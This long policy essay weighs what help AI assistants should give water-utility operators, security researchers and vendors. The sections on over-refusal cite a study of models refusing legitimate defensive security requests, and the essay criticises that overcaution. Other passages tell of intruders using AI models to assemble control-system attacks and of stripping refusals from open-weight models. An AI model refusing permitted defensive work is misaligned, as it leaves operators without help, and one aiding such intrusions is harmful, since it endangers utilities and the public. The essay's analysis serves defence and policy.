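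The events of 2026 mostly support Dragos's view. A password stopped Claude in Monterrey, and the July attackers succeeded where PLCs were open to the internet. But Dragos also says that attackers need less knowledge of control systems as AI gets better at recognising them. Dragos found poorly separated networks in most of its assessments, so a tool that quickly finds and uses such familiar weaknesses is dangerous even if it never invents a new attack.

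Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 100 intruders get into the office networks of water utilities in a year, that ten of them notice the control system and try to reach it, and that one in ten of those attempts succeeds. One utility loses control of its equipment. Now suppose that AI points out the control system to 50 of the 100 and that the defences hold as well as before:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 utilities.

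The number of successful attempts has risen fivefold without a new exploit or a more skilled attacker. If the utilities improved their passwords and firewalls so that only one attempt in 50 succeeded, the number would fall back to one. Utilities can make those improvements themselves, whatever model the intruder uses. An AI developer has more influence over how many intruders make an attempt, because it decides what its model will do for a stranger inside a utility's network.

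## Which security norms carry over to an AI assistant

Many of the sector's norms concern what to tell strangers about a plant's weaknesses. An AI assistant, meaning a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks, deals with strangers all day. The argument for applying those norms to it has four steps:

1. Flaws in industrial equipment stay open for years.
2. The sector therefore spreads protective information widely and working exploits narrowly.
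3. An assistant that answers anyone acts like a publisher.
4. So by default it should explain and protect, and should not produce working attacks.

### Whether the premises hold

Few people dispute that flaws stay unpatched for a long time, at least deep inside the control network, but that alone is not a reason to withhold information about them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tie the case for publishing a flaw to how easily it can be fixed. They argue that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because a patch is quick to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically. They contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system.

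An insecure PLC is like a lock in that it takes much longer to fix or replace than ordinary software, so a public exploit stays useful to attackers for years. A public warning still does a lot of good, because operators can protect the PLC with compensating controls until it is fixed or replaced.

The second premise describes what most of the sector does, though some people have always disagreed. When CERT/CC (2000) adopted its 45-day rule, it wrote "We will not distribute exploits", because in its experience exploits harmed many more people than they helped. According to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, a website that sometimes released exploit code, thought exploits were often the best way to explain a problem. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* no longer includes the sentence quoted above, but CISA still keeps exploits out of its advisories.

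Protective information travels widely. The US agencies marked their August warning about Siemens controllers as free to share, and WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed it on to water utilities the next day. The rest goes to fewer people. Before a flaw is public, CERT/CC gives information to trusted contacts who can help with a solution, including critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk.

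The third premise is the most open to doubt because a conversation with an assistant feels private, but a developer that lets its model answer one stranger's request is letting it answer the same request from everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For an AI developer, that is almost literally the choice. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay about the principles Anthropic gives its models, adds that users will find out which requests work and tell each other, so it calls for a rule that works even if users largely know it.

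Vendors and plants can study a published exploit and prepare for it, but they never see one that an assistant writes for a single intruder. Levy's defence of exploits doesn't apply to that case because defenders learn nothing. An assistant can also adapt its answer and fix what fails. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication most helps attackers who can apply knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. An assistant that writes the code also helps people who couldn't have applied it. But there is room for exceptions, because a developer can check who is asking, keep records and close an account, none of which a publisher can do with its readers.

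Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to borrow disclosure norms from software security, where the conditions are different. The warning applies less to AI assistance with industrial control systems, because only the source of the information is new. The flaws, plants and repair times are the ones the sector's norms were made for.

The conclusion still needs a reason for using a fixed default instead of case-by-case judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers judgment, but it accepts clear rules where errors would do severe harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the assistant. All three conditions apply to requests for working attacks on plants. They apply much less to requests for an explanation, so an assistant can be flexible with those.

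### Four ways to picture the assistant

People who disagree about what an assistant should do are often picturing different things.

| Model | Duties it implies | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference library | Give anyone what is already published, without asking why | A library doesn't write programs or adapt a book to the reader's plant |
| Hired contractor | Do the client's work, keep it confidential, stop if it looks unsafe | A contractor knows the client and has seen the site |
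| Fellow researcher | Share technical detail, check each other's work, follow disclosure rules | Researchers trust colleagues whose record they know |
| Advisory publisher | Tell everyone what defenders need and leave exploits out | People check an advisory before it goes out, and readers can't ask it for more |

An AI assistant should treat questions about how things work as a library does, without requiring a reason. For example, anyone should be able to ask how Stuxnet hid from the operators at Natanz without explaining why. The library is no longer a good model when a user asks the assistant to build something.

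An AI assistant usually has only what the user typed, whereas the water works' contractor has a contract with the town, has been in the dosing room, and can phone a technician before touching anything. The contractor is still the most tempting model for a business that sells AI, because customers want work done. An assistant can copy the contractor's habit of asking what else is connected before recommending a change.

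Researchers share exploits with each other, so treating an AI assistant as a fellow researcher would permit the most help. That sharing depends on knowing the colleague, and a developer could partly replace this familiarity by checking users' identities and past work.

The advisory publisher is the best comparison for an assistant open to everyone. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* describes the goal of coordinated disclosure as helping users make more informed decisions about securing their systems. That goal creates a duty to be useful as well as a reason for restraint, and an assistant that only tells a technician to consult a professional doesn't fulfil that duty. The assistant should also direct the technician to the vendor's own notice, because models do invent details and nobody reviews its answers before the technician reads them.

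### "The information is already public"

Critics of refusals often say that an attacker could have looked everything up. *Mapping the Risks* (2004), by the research organisation RAND, contains a serious version of this argument. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies took maps and similar data offline. To judge whether this helped, RAND considered how useful the information was to an attacker, whether it was available elsewhere, and what the downsides of restricting it would be. According to *Mapping the Risks*, restriction may bring little or no security benefit if other sources are readily available. Fewer than 1% of the 629 federal data sets RAND studied seemed to have notable value to attackers, Nextgov's *Rand* (2004) reported.

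The intrusions of 2026 show why it isn't enough to test whether each piece of information is already public. In the cases that Dragos and NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described, the attackers relied on public information and used AI to put it together. Putting it together took the most effort, and a finished script that suits a particular target isn't on the public web just because the information behind it is.

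The objection does hold against refusals to explain. If an assistant won't summarise a public advisory, an attacker loses a few minutes, but a technician may give up.

### Refusals and small utilities

If an AI assistant refuses to help, a refinery with a security team can work around the refusal and an attacker can switch to another tool, but a water works with two technicians may have nobody else to ask.

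*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused legitimate requests, using 2,390 from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The models date from 2024 and the competition wasn't about plants, so current rates for plant operators could be quite different. But the problem persists. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones.

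These refusals break the norm they are meant to serve, because the sector gives help with hardening to everyone. The study is therefore evidence against careless refusals, but not against withholding exploits, since a small utility seldom needs a working attack on its own PLC.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without a provider's checks and train away its refusals. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. If so, a refusal by one company only delays a determined attacker.

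A delay helps a plant, although less than one would like. Suppose open-weight models can do a given task six months after the restricted ones. If plants stop for maintenance once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, half will have had a chance to patch in that time. All of them will have had time to take a modem off the internet. Some attackers also don't switch to open-weight models. The Monterrey intruder used Claude and GPT, whose developers set the terms of use.

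As open-weight models improve, the case for withholding attacks therefore gets weaker and protective help becomes more important. If attackers will soon have a capable assistant whatever the large developers do, the technicians need one to help protect their systems.

### Intent

The wording of a request rarely shows the user's intent, and asking the user doesn't solve this. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Accepting every such claim would be no better, since an intruder can type the same sentence.

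Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at inferring intent, partly from longer conversations. That would help with clumsy refusals, but someone planning to attack a water utility can probably keep up a pretence for an hour. It seems safer to judge what the output could do and, if it could do harm, to check the asker's authority. Anthropic takes a similar view of penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

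Intent still matters when a user reveals that it is harmful. If a user announces a plan to poison a town, the assistant should refuse to help, even with requests that look harmless.

### Four questions for any request

The argument and the replies to the objections lead to four questions:

1. What part of the plant could the output affect? A summary of past readings affects nothing directly, while a change to the PLC's program affects the water.
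2. Can someone test it or undo it before it matters? A technician can try a firewall rule on spare equipment and remove it. Nobody can take back an overdose that people have drunk.
3. Does it help defenders more than attackers, beyond what is already published? This is RAND's test applied to the finished output.
4. Can anyone check the asker's authority? A town can confirm that someone works for it, but a sentence in a chat can't.

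An honest technician can cause an accident by acting on a bad answer, so the questions about effects and testing apply even to people the developer trusts completely. If an output could disturb the process and nobody can test it first, a qualified person has to review it before anyone uses it in the plant. The user's authority is decisive when an output would help attackers more than defenders, but it is irrelevant to most requests.

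Suppose a technician at the water works pastes in a new advisory about the dosing PLC and asks what it means and how to protect the PLC until the spring outage. The explanation can't affect the plant. A new firewall rule could, if it cut the PLC off from the operator screen, but the technicians can test the rule and reverse it. The advisory is public and the advice mostly helps defenders, so it doesn't matter who is asking. The assistant should answer fully and warn against scanning the PLC while it is dosing.

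Now suppose that someone claims to be the same technician, which nobody can check in an ordinary chat, and asks for a program that uses the flaw to stop the PLC. They say that the town council won't pay for a new controller and that a demonstration might persuade it. The reason is believable and even sympathetic, but the program could stop the dosing and goes well beyond what is in the advisory. Although the technicians could try it on a spare PLC, nothing would prevent its use elsewhere, and it would work on every unpatched PLC of that type.

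The assistant should decline to write the program but help with the underlying problem. It could draft a page for the council that explains the advisory, what a day without chlorination would involve, and what the cheaper protections cost. Proof of employment wouldn't change this, because the town can authorise tests only on its own PLC, and the program would also work on PLCs that belong to others.

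### What the developers' policies require

The usage policies of the three large American developers partly follow this argument. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from helping to disrupt critical infrastructure, including power grids and water treatment. It has been in force since 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old.

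| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Bans helping to disrupt it | Names it only as an area where automated high-stakes actions need human review | Doesn't name it |
| Attacks on other people's systems | Banned | Banned | Bans malware and disruption of others' "infrastructure or services" |
| Security testing | Allowed on one's own systems or with the owner's authorisation | No general rule, but case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | No general rule, but exceptions where public benefit outweighs harm |
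| AI that controls equipment | A person who can stop it, and limits that don't depend on the model | Human review | No specific rule |

All three usage policies prohibit what the intruder at the water works would be doing. But an intruder won't follow rules for users, so the protection depends on what the model produces and what the developer blocks. Anthropic has published more detail on this for Claude Fable 5. It intended to block sabotage of physical processes outright, and to block security assessments of control systems until it could limit them to people it had checked. It classed patch management, firewall configuration and questions about old flaws as harmless. This approach is close to the default in the argument, including the part about being useful, which the usage policies mostly leave out.

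Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now relaxes the safeguards for approved users, but it allows authorised attacks on critical infrastructure only in its highest tier and bans physical damage in every tier.

The policies differ most over models that control equipment. If hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and a fault could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as those on pressure or dose. Plant engineers would recognise these last two rules from Mustard's rule about dependence and the separate safety shut-off.

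OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions but does not require an independent limit on them. At the waterworks, a tired technician could approve a wrong dose that the model suggested, and that policy alone would not require anything to stop the pump.

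## AI help for plant operators

AI developers set rules for their customers in usage policies. Plant operators can also use voluntary government guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), which CISA, Australia's cyber centre and seven partner agencies published on 3 December 2025.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including the ways it fails, and train staff to work with it.
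2. Consider whether the plant needs it, since an older technology may do the job, and settle who will see the plant's data.
3. Set up governance, so that people know who is responsible for the system and test it away from the live process first.
4. Build in human oversight and a way to keep running safely when the AI fails.

The agencies place different kinds of AI at different levels of the Purdue model. Predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a value or flag an unusual one, typically work at levels 0 to 3. At the water works, such a model might warn that the dosing pump is wearing out. Language models typically work among the business systems at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. This placement describes common practice and doesn't forbid other uses. Siemens has since put a language model into the software that programs its controllers.

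The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, because they can produce plausible but false answers. That reason will weaken as models become more accurate, but the guidance also raises problems that depend less on accuracy. Tracing why a model gave an answer is hard, which complicates audits and safety certification, and a model may respond too slowly for a control loop.

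Most of the practical advice adapts existing plant practices. The plant should push data out to the AI system, ideally through a data diode, so that the system has no standing connection into the plant. People should take part in critical decisions, because a problem caused by an AI system in direct control can grow before anyone notices. The process must be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control, and the operator should decide in advance how bad the AI's outputs have to get before that happens.

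The AI also needs its own identity in the logs. If an AI agent used a technician's login, an investigator couldn't tell which of them had changed the set point. Finally, CISA and its partners want vendors to tell customers about signs that an AI product can give improper advice, which extends the norm of publishing flaws to cover bad answers.

### Nine kinds of help

The guidance doesn't specify which requests an assistant should accept. This section uses the four questions from the previous section to judge what a general-purpose language model should help with at a small plant, starting with the help that can do the least damage.

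| Kind of help | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an advisory | Defensible | None |
| Building an inventory | Defensible under conditions | No scanning of the running plant, and the operator controls the list |
| Ranking patches | Defensible under conditions | Technicians supply the facts about exposure and decide |
| Drafting detection rules | Defensible under conditions | Test on recorded traffic, and raise alarms without blocking |
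| Reviewing control logic offline | Defensible under conditions | Work on a copy, and don't treat a clean result as approval |
| Writing control logic | Defensible under conditions | Qualified review, realistic testing, installation during an outage |
| Advising during an upset | Defensible under conditions | An independent measurement confirms the diagnosis, and a person acts |
| Changing a live process | Not defensible | |
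| Touching a safety system | Not defensible | |

### Documents and records

The safest request is to explain a public advisory, but a wrong answer can still do harm. If the model tells the technicians that their version of the PLC isn't affected when it is, they may leave the flaw unfixed for years. But they can check their version against the vendor's list in a minute, and without help they might not have read the advisory.

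An inventory needs more care. The quick way to build one is to scan the network, which caused several of the accidents in Duggan's report. An assistant can instead work from purchase records, photographs of labels and saved configurations, and point out where they disagree. The finished list would save an intruder a lot of reconnaissance, which is a reason to control who can see it. Operators still need the list, because they won't protect equipment they have forgotten about, such as an old modem.

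Ranking patches affects the plant indirectly, by determining which flaws stay open. A model may have the published severity scores but no information that a plant's dosing PLC is connected to a modem. If it confidently gives a wrong ranking, the most dangerous flaw could stay open until next year's maintenance outage. Technicians who rely on the scores alone can make the same mistake, and Dragos found that many of those scores were wrong. The assistant should ask what each device controls and who can reach it, and explain its ranking.

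A detection rule tells monitoring software to raise an alarm when it sees a certain pattern in the network traffic. The main danger is false alarms, which the agencies warn can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Suppose a rule checks 20,000 messages a day and wrongly flags one in 2,000:

20,000 × 365 / 2,000 = 3,650 false alarms a year.

If one real attack happens that year and the rule catches it, one alarm in 3,651 is real. The two technicians will probably have stopped checking the alarms long before that one arrives. They should first run a draft rule on a few weeks of recorded traffic, and let it raise alarms but not block anything.

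### Control logic

Vendors now sell assistants for programming PLCs, which is some of the most skilled work in a plant. In April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. A June update lets it generate a whole project from a plain-language description of a machine, according to *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level* (Motion and Mechatronics, 2026). Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* that a rival product from Rockwell will link AI agents across engineering, operations and maintenance.

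Siemens says its agent is two to five times faster than manual work and produces solutions of up to 80% higher quality. Siemens doesn't explain in the announcement how it measured quality. Its *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* adds that the agent tests its own work before engineers review it.

Academic tests suggest that the engineers' review is essential. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every control cycle. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled into runnable code, but only 72% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best with a single attempt, at 84% correct.

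Many of the faulty programs would have passed a casual test. Of 157 failures the researchers examined closely, 98 ended with the right outputs and went wrong only earlier in the run. In a dosing program, such a fault could release a burst of chlorine that ends before anyone looks at the screen.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real plant work by connecting the programs to simulated machines. It covered 100 manufacturing tasks under 473 sets of conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involved one basic function, but in only 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs shared equipment. In the hard cases, its programs also broke a safety rule about 65% of the time when controlling motion and 32% of the time when handling materials. An example is a program that signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the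 gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably fix its errors. Kim and colleagues tried four workflows that added verification and found no consistent improvement. In one case, a program passed its checks because both relied on the same misreading of a sensor signal. But Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83% by generating five programs for each task and choosing among them using tests written beforehand.

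Stronger models have come out since, and most of these figures come from single attempts without tools, so current products probably do better. But no amount of self-checking is certain to catch a shared misunderstanding, and it takes someone who knows the plant to notice it.

Offline review is therefore easier to defend than having a model write the program. If a model reviews a copy of the dosing program and raises a false alarm, the technicians lose an hour. A missed fault is more worrying because the technicians may take "no problems found" as approval. Neither study measured how many faults a model finds in a program that a person wrote, so the technicians should treat its findings only as leads.

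When a model writes the program, someone who can read it has to review it and test it on a simulator or a spare PLC, checking the intermediate steps as well as the final result. The technicians should install it during an outage and keep the old version. At the water works, the reviewer would probably be the contractor, so the town would still have to pay an engineer. Using the model would save some of the engineer's hours, though perhaps fewer than the vendors' figures suggest. Contractors write faulty programs too, so their programs should go through the same tests.

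### Advice during an upset

During an upset, a disturbance that pushes a process out of its normal range, alarms can come so fast that they overwhelm operators. *From Detection to Action* (2026) gives this as a reason for using AI agents. The laboratory behind the paper has funding from ABB, which makes control equipment. Operators at a small plant may also have nobody else to ask at night. But they have little time during an upset to check whether an AI's advice is right.

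*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested how well seven recent models diagnosed faults in 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant. In some trials the models also received a specialised diagnostic program's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% |
| Language model that saw the program's answer | 77.43% |
| Diagnostic program alone | 83.33% |

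The program helped the models, but a plant that already had the program would have done better using it alone. The models' errors came mostly from not following the program's correct advice. In 295 cases the program was right and the model alone was wrong, and the model was still wrong in 140 of them after receiving the advice. In the 99 cases where the model alone was right and the program was wrong, the advice led the model to a wrong answer only 15 times. Choosing the right source every time would have given 92.76% accuracy, so a better way of combining the two could improve results considerably.

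Another experiment shows the value of checking a model's proposals before carrying them out. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had four small language models respond to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated acetone plant. Without the models, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With three of the models, it stopped in only five to eight when a separate step screened their actions. The fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no screening, seven when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model did. Screening by another model can apparently be worse than no screening, at least when the models are this weak.

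In four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated could have kept the plant running. An assistant that always looks for a way to keep it running could waste the time an operator needs for an orderly shutdown.

A plant operator can defensibly use a language model to explain a problem and suggest things to check. The operator should confirm the model's diagnosis with a measurement that doesn't come through the suspect sensor or screen, and should make any change personally. If there is no time to confirm the diagnosis, the operator should follow the plant's emergency procedure and consult the assistant later.

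### Live changes and safety systems

If a model changes a live process by itself, a wrong answer can directly cause a wrong dose. There are still serious reasons to allow it. The models in the acetone plant acted without waiting for a person and prevented most of the stops. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) also argues that AI can watch a process around the clock without getting tired, which two technicians can't do.

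But the acetone plant was a simulation, and the screening step predicted each action's consequences with a model that matched the plant exactly, which isn't possible for a real plant. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model was much better at tuning a water tank's controller than at controlling the tank directly. This points to having an ordinary controller run the loop while the language model proposes settings for a person to approve. Letting it act without approval isn't defensible yet, although good results from trials in real plants could change that.

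The case against letting a model touch a safety system is stronger. The shut-off has to work when everything else has failed, including the assistant and the technician who trusted it, and intruders may target it too, as they did in the Triton attack. Using the same model to write the dosing program and the shut-off's program could also make both layers fail together, because the model might misread the same sensor signal in both, much as happened with the program and its checks in PLCWorld.

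A complete ban on AI help would be hard on the people who maintain safety systems, since they have long manuals to read and test records to write up. An assistant can help with these documents, but it should not change the shut-off's program or limits, or help anyone bypass the shut-off.

### Plant data that attackers also want

An assistant gives better answers when it knows more about the plant. The network diagram lets it tell whether a new firewall rule would cut off the operator screen, and the PLC's program lets it look for the cause of a dosing fault. The same files would give an intruder much of the process knowledge that ZionSiphon's author lacked.

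CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by others. Even everyday readings need some care, because a model trained on them may retain information about the plant's activity for much longer than the plant would. The agencies suggest that the contract specify whether the vendor may train on the data, where the data are stored and whether the operator can switch off the AI features. The operator should also ask how long the developer keeps its logs.

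NERC's information protection standard, CIP-011, requires power grid operators to identify information that someone could use to attack their more important control systems, such as network layouts, and to handle it securely. A grid engineer who pastes a network diagram into an outside chat service without approval may therefore be breaking a binding rule. The equivalent guidance for water utilities is only advisory.

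The easiest protection is to send the AI less information. The technicians can replace names and addresses with placeholders and paste in only the lines of the program they are asking about. This is enough for many questions, but not for reviewing a whole program, because the fault may lie in how its parts interact.

A plant can also run the model on its own computers. MTDCNC's *Siemens Engineering Copilot TIA brings autonomous AI-powered automation* reports that Siemens delivered the beta version of an earlier assistant as a cloud service, but Rockwell Automation (2025) announced a small language model that works offline. On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration with the chipmaker NVIDIA of an agent that writes PLC code entirely on local hardware. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) explains that the agent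 starts with no access and can use only the files and connections that somebody has approved. The companies gave no results for code quality or safety. Rockwell expects to start selling the underlying platform in early 2027.

Models that a plant can run itself are usually weaker, but this may matter less when they can generate and test several programs. Chen and colleagues ran one of their eight models, Qwen3.6-27B, locally. With one attempt per task, it got 70% right, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. When both models could generate five programs and test them, the scores were 83% and 87%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to four.

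If a plant runs a model on site, someone has to maintain the computer, and an intruder who reached it could ask the assistant to explain the plant. The computer therefore needs at least as much protection as the engineering workstation. A town with two technicians might reasonably use a hosted assistant for general questions and leave work on complete files to its contractor.

### Skill loss and over-reliance

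Many of the conditions above rely on a person noticing a wrong answer. The agencies warn that heavy use of AI may cause staff to lose manual skills and miss whatever the AI misses. This problem predates language models, and *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes how automation leaves control-room operators disengaged, then suddenly makes them essential when it fails.

A more accurate assistant can even let more errors through. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, and that the technicians are suspicious of it and catch nine out of ten of those. The share of suggestions that are wrong and get past them is:

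0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200.

A better version is wrong only 2% of the time. After months of good advice, the technicians have relaxed and catch only one wrong suggestion in five:

0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, or about one in 60.

The numbers are invented, but research on people working with AI gives some reason for concern. Kim cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. Kim also cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two does alone. That research wasn't about plant technicians, so the effects at a water works could be larger or smaller.

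A technician who had spent three years approving suggestions might have struggled to run the pump by hand, as the workers in Braham did in July 2026. The water works should schedule regular shifts without the assistant. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

### A question at 2 a.m.

The technician on night duty at the water works sees two chlorine readings that disagree. The set point is 1.0 milligrams per litre. The dosing PLC's sensor shows 1.0, but the sensor for the shut-off, which stops the dosing at 4, shows 2.4. The technician asks a general-purpose assistant what is wrong.

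The assistant should first explain that the PLC's normal reading is weak evidence that the chlorine level is normal. The PLC adjusts the pump until its own sensor shows 1.0, so that sensor will show about 1.0 even if it reads below the true level. In that case, the PLC is adding too much chlorine and the shut-off's sensor is right. If the shut-off's sensor is the faulty one, the water is fine and the danger is an unnecessary shutdown. The operator can't tell from the two readings which sensor is faulty.

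The assistant should therefore ask the technician to test a water sample by hand. It can list ordinary causes, such as a dirty sensor or a blocked sample line, and explain how to check for each. It should not guess which sensor is wrong and recommend a new dose, because a wrong guess would change what people drink. None of this requires a network diagram or proof of who is asking.

If the hand test gives 2.3, the dosing sensor is reading low and the water contains more than twice the intended amount of chlorine. The technician then has to call the supervisor and follow the works' procedure for a failed sensor, which may mean dosing by hand. The assistant can help interpret the procedure and write up the night's events. It should also suggest checking whether anyone has used the maintenance link, since an intruder can cause a false reading.

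The technician then worries that the shut-off will stop the dosing before morning and asks how to bypass it. The assistant should decline, even if it could verify that the technician works there. The shut-off is the only automatic protection left while the dosing sensor is wrong, and the shut-off's own sensor has just proved accurate. The works should have a written procedure for any bypass and a named person who can authorise it. The assistant can tell the technician to wake that person up.

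## AI help for security researchers and equipment vendors

Plant staff rarely need to know how to break their own equipment, but security researchers do, because a vendor seldom repairs a flaw until someone has found it and shown that it is real. Much of the help researchers want from an AI model is therefore help an attacker would also want.

### What counts as authorised research

Research on control equipment can reasonably be considered authorised if the researcher owns the equipment or has the owner's permission to test it, the equipment isn't connected to a running process, and the researcher has decided beforehand whom to tell about a flaw and when to publish it. Someone who buys a dosing PLC, tests it on a bench and plans to report any flaws through CISA meets all three conditions. Finding the same model through an internet search and probing it doesn't meet them, even if the researcher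 has good intentions.

The definition doesn't require the vendor's permission. Anthropic is stricter about its own research. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, and in closed products only with authorisation. That seems right for a company that searches on a very large scale, but applying the same rule to everyone would let vendors veto research that might embarrass them.

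US copyright law can still hinder security researchers because it restricts breaking the digital locks on software. Researchers rely on an exemption that comes up for renewal. Written comments on the next renewal were due on 28 September, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

A plant can accept the risks of security testing only for itself. Suppose 3,000 sites use the same dosing PLC, and one town lets a researcher test its controller. The town can accept the risk that the test breaks that controller, but a working exploit would threaten all 3,000 sites, so the researcher has to report the finding to the vendor and keep the exploit in the lab. Similarly, the vendor can invite researchers to attack its product but can't authorize them to test it at the town's plant.

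### From a summary to a live test

The four questions about effects, testing, benefit and authority give these verdicts on what a model should do for researchers and vendors.

| Kind of help | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising published flaws | Defensible | None |
| Reviewing source code | Defensible under conditions | The code is public, or the user has a right to it, and findings go to whoever can fix them |
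| Analysing firmware | Defensible under conditions | The user owns the device or has permission, and has a disclosure plan |
| Confirming that a flaw is real | Defensible under conditions | A checked researcher or the vendor, a bench, and the least harmful proof that will do |
| Producing a working exploit | Defensible only for a few checked teams | The vendor's agreement, an isolated laboratory, and a need that a safer test can't meet |
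| Extending an exploit to other products | Defensible only for a few checked teams | The agreement of each product's vendor |
| Testing on a live plant | Not defensible | |

Source code review helps defenders most when the reviewer can also repair the code. A vendor that checks its own program before selling it may never need to issue a security advisory. Attackers can also review open-source code, but an AI that refused to review it for anyone would mainly leave the flaws for them to find.

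Firmware, the software built into a device, is harder to judge. Outsiders seldom have the source code, so they have to work backwards from the machine code, which AI makes much easier. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who say attackers can also use AI to examine firmware, or to study a vendor's patch for clues to the flaw it fixes. Banning this help would leave vendors as almost the only people able to look for flaws in their own products, which is a poor arrangement given how many insecure features they have shipped. The model can fairly freely explain what a piece of firmware does, but the conditions should apply once the user asks it to look for weaknesses.

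Extending an exploit to other products, as Forescout's researchers did with Claude, combines the useful task of finding which products share a flaw with the dangerous one of adapting the attack to each. A vendor needs to know which of its other controllers share the flaw so that its advisory can list them all. It can usually find out by comparing their code, without building a version of the attack for each model.

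Testing on a live plant is unacceptable even with the operator's consent, for the same reason that scanning one is. The operator can have the same test done on a replica, or during an outage with the pump disconnected.

### When the proof is also the attack

The verdict on confirmation is the hardest of these. Vendors need proof that a reported flaw is real because checking reports takes engineers' time, and some of the reports models produce are false. According to Anthropic, by 2 November 2026 outside security firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. The firms confirmed 94.2% of them, and the other 367 were wrong.

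People may also leave a real flaw alone until someone shows that it matters. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several flaws in it in 2024, but the maintainers didn't fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security firm called Calif used AI to build working exploits, and the repairs followed. This is good evidence for letting some researchers build exploits instead of banning the practice entirely.

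A researcher can often prove a flaw in office software by crashing it on a test machine, which gives an attacker little to use. But on a programmable logic controller (PLC) that controls dosing, the crash itself is the harm, so code that proves the flaw to the vendor would work just as well for an intruder.

One option is for the researcher to send the vendor a description of the vulnerability and let the vendor, which has the source code and spare controllers, write its own test. This avoids creating an exploit outside the company, but it works only if the vendor is willing and competent.

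A researcher can also build a harmless demonstration, which uses the flaw only to do something trivial, such as changing a value that the controller doesn't use. The researcher sends it privately, and only to the vendor. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because an expert who stole the demonstration could probably turn it into an attack. If a flaw can only be used to stop the PLC, no harmless demonstration is possible.

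A neutral laboratory can reproduce the flaw and confirm it, as the one in Idaho does when a vendor won't cooperate. The vendor then has credible evidence of the flaw, and fewer people have the dangerous file.

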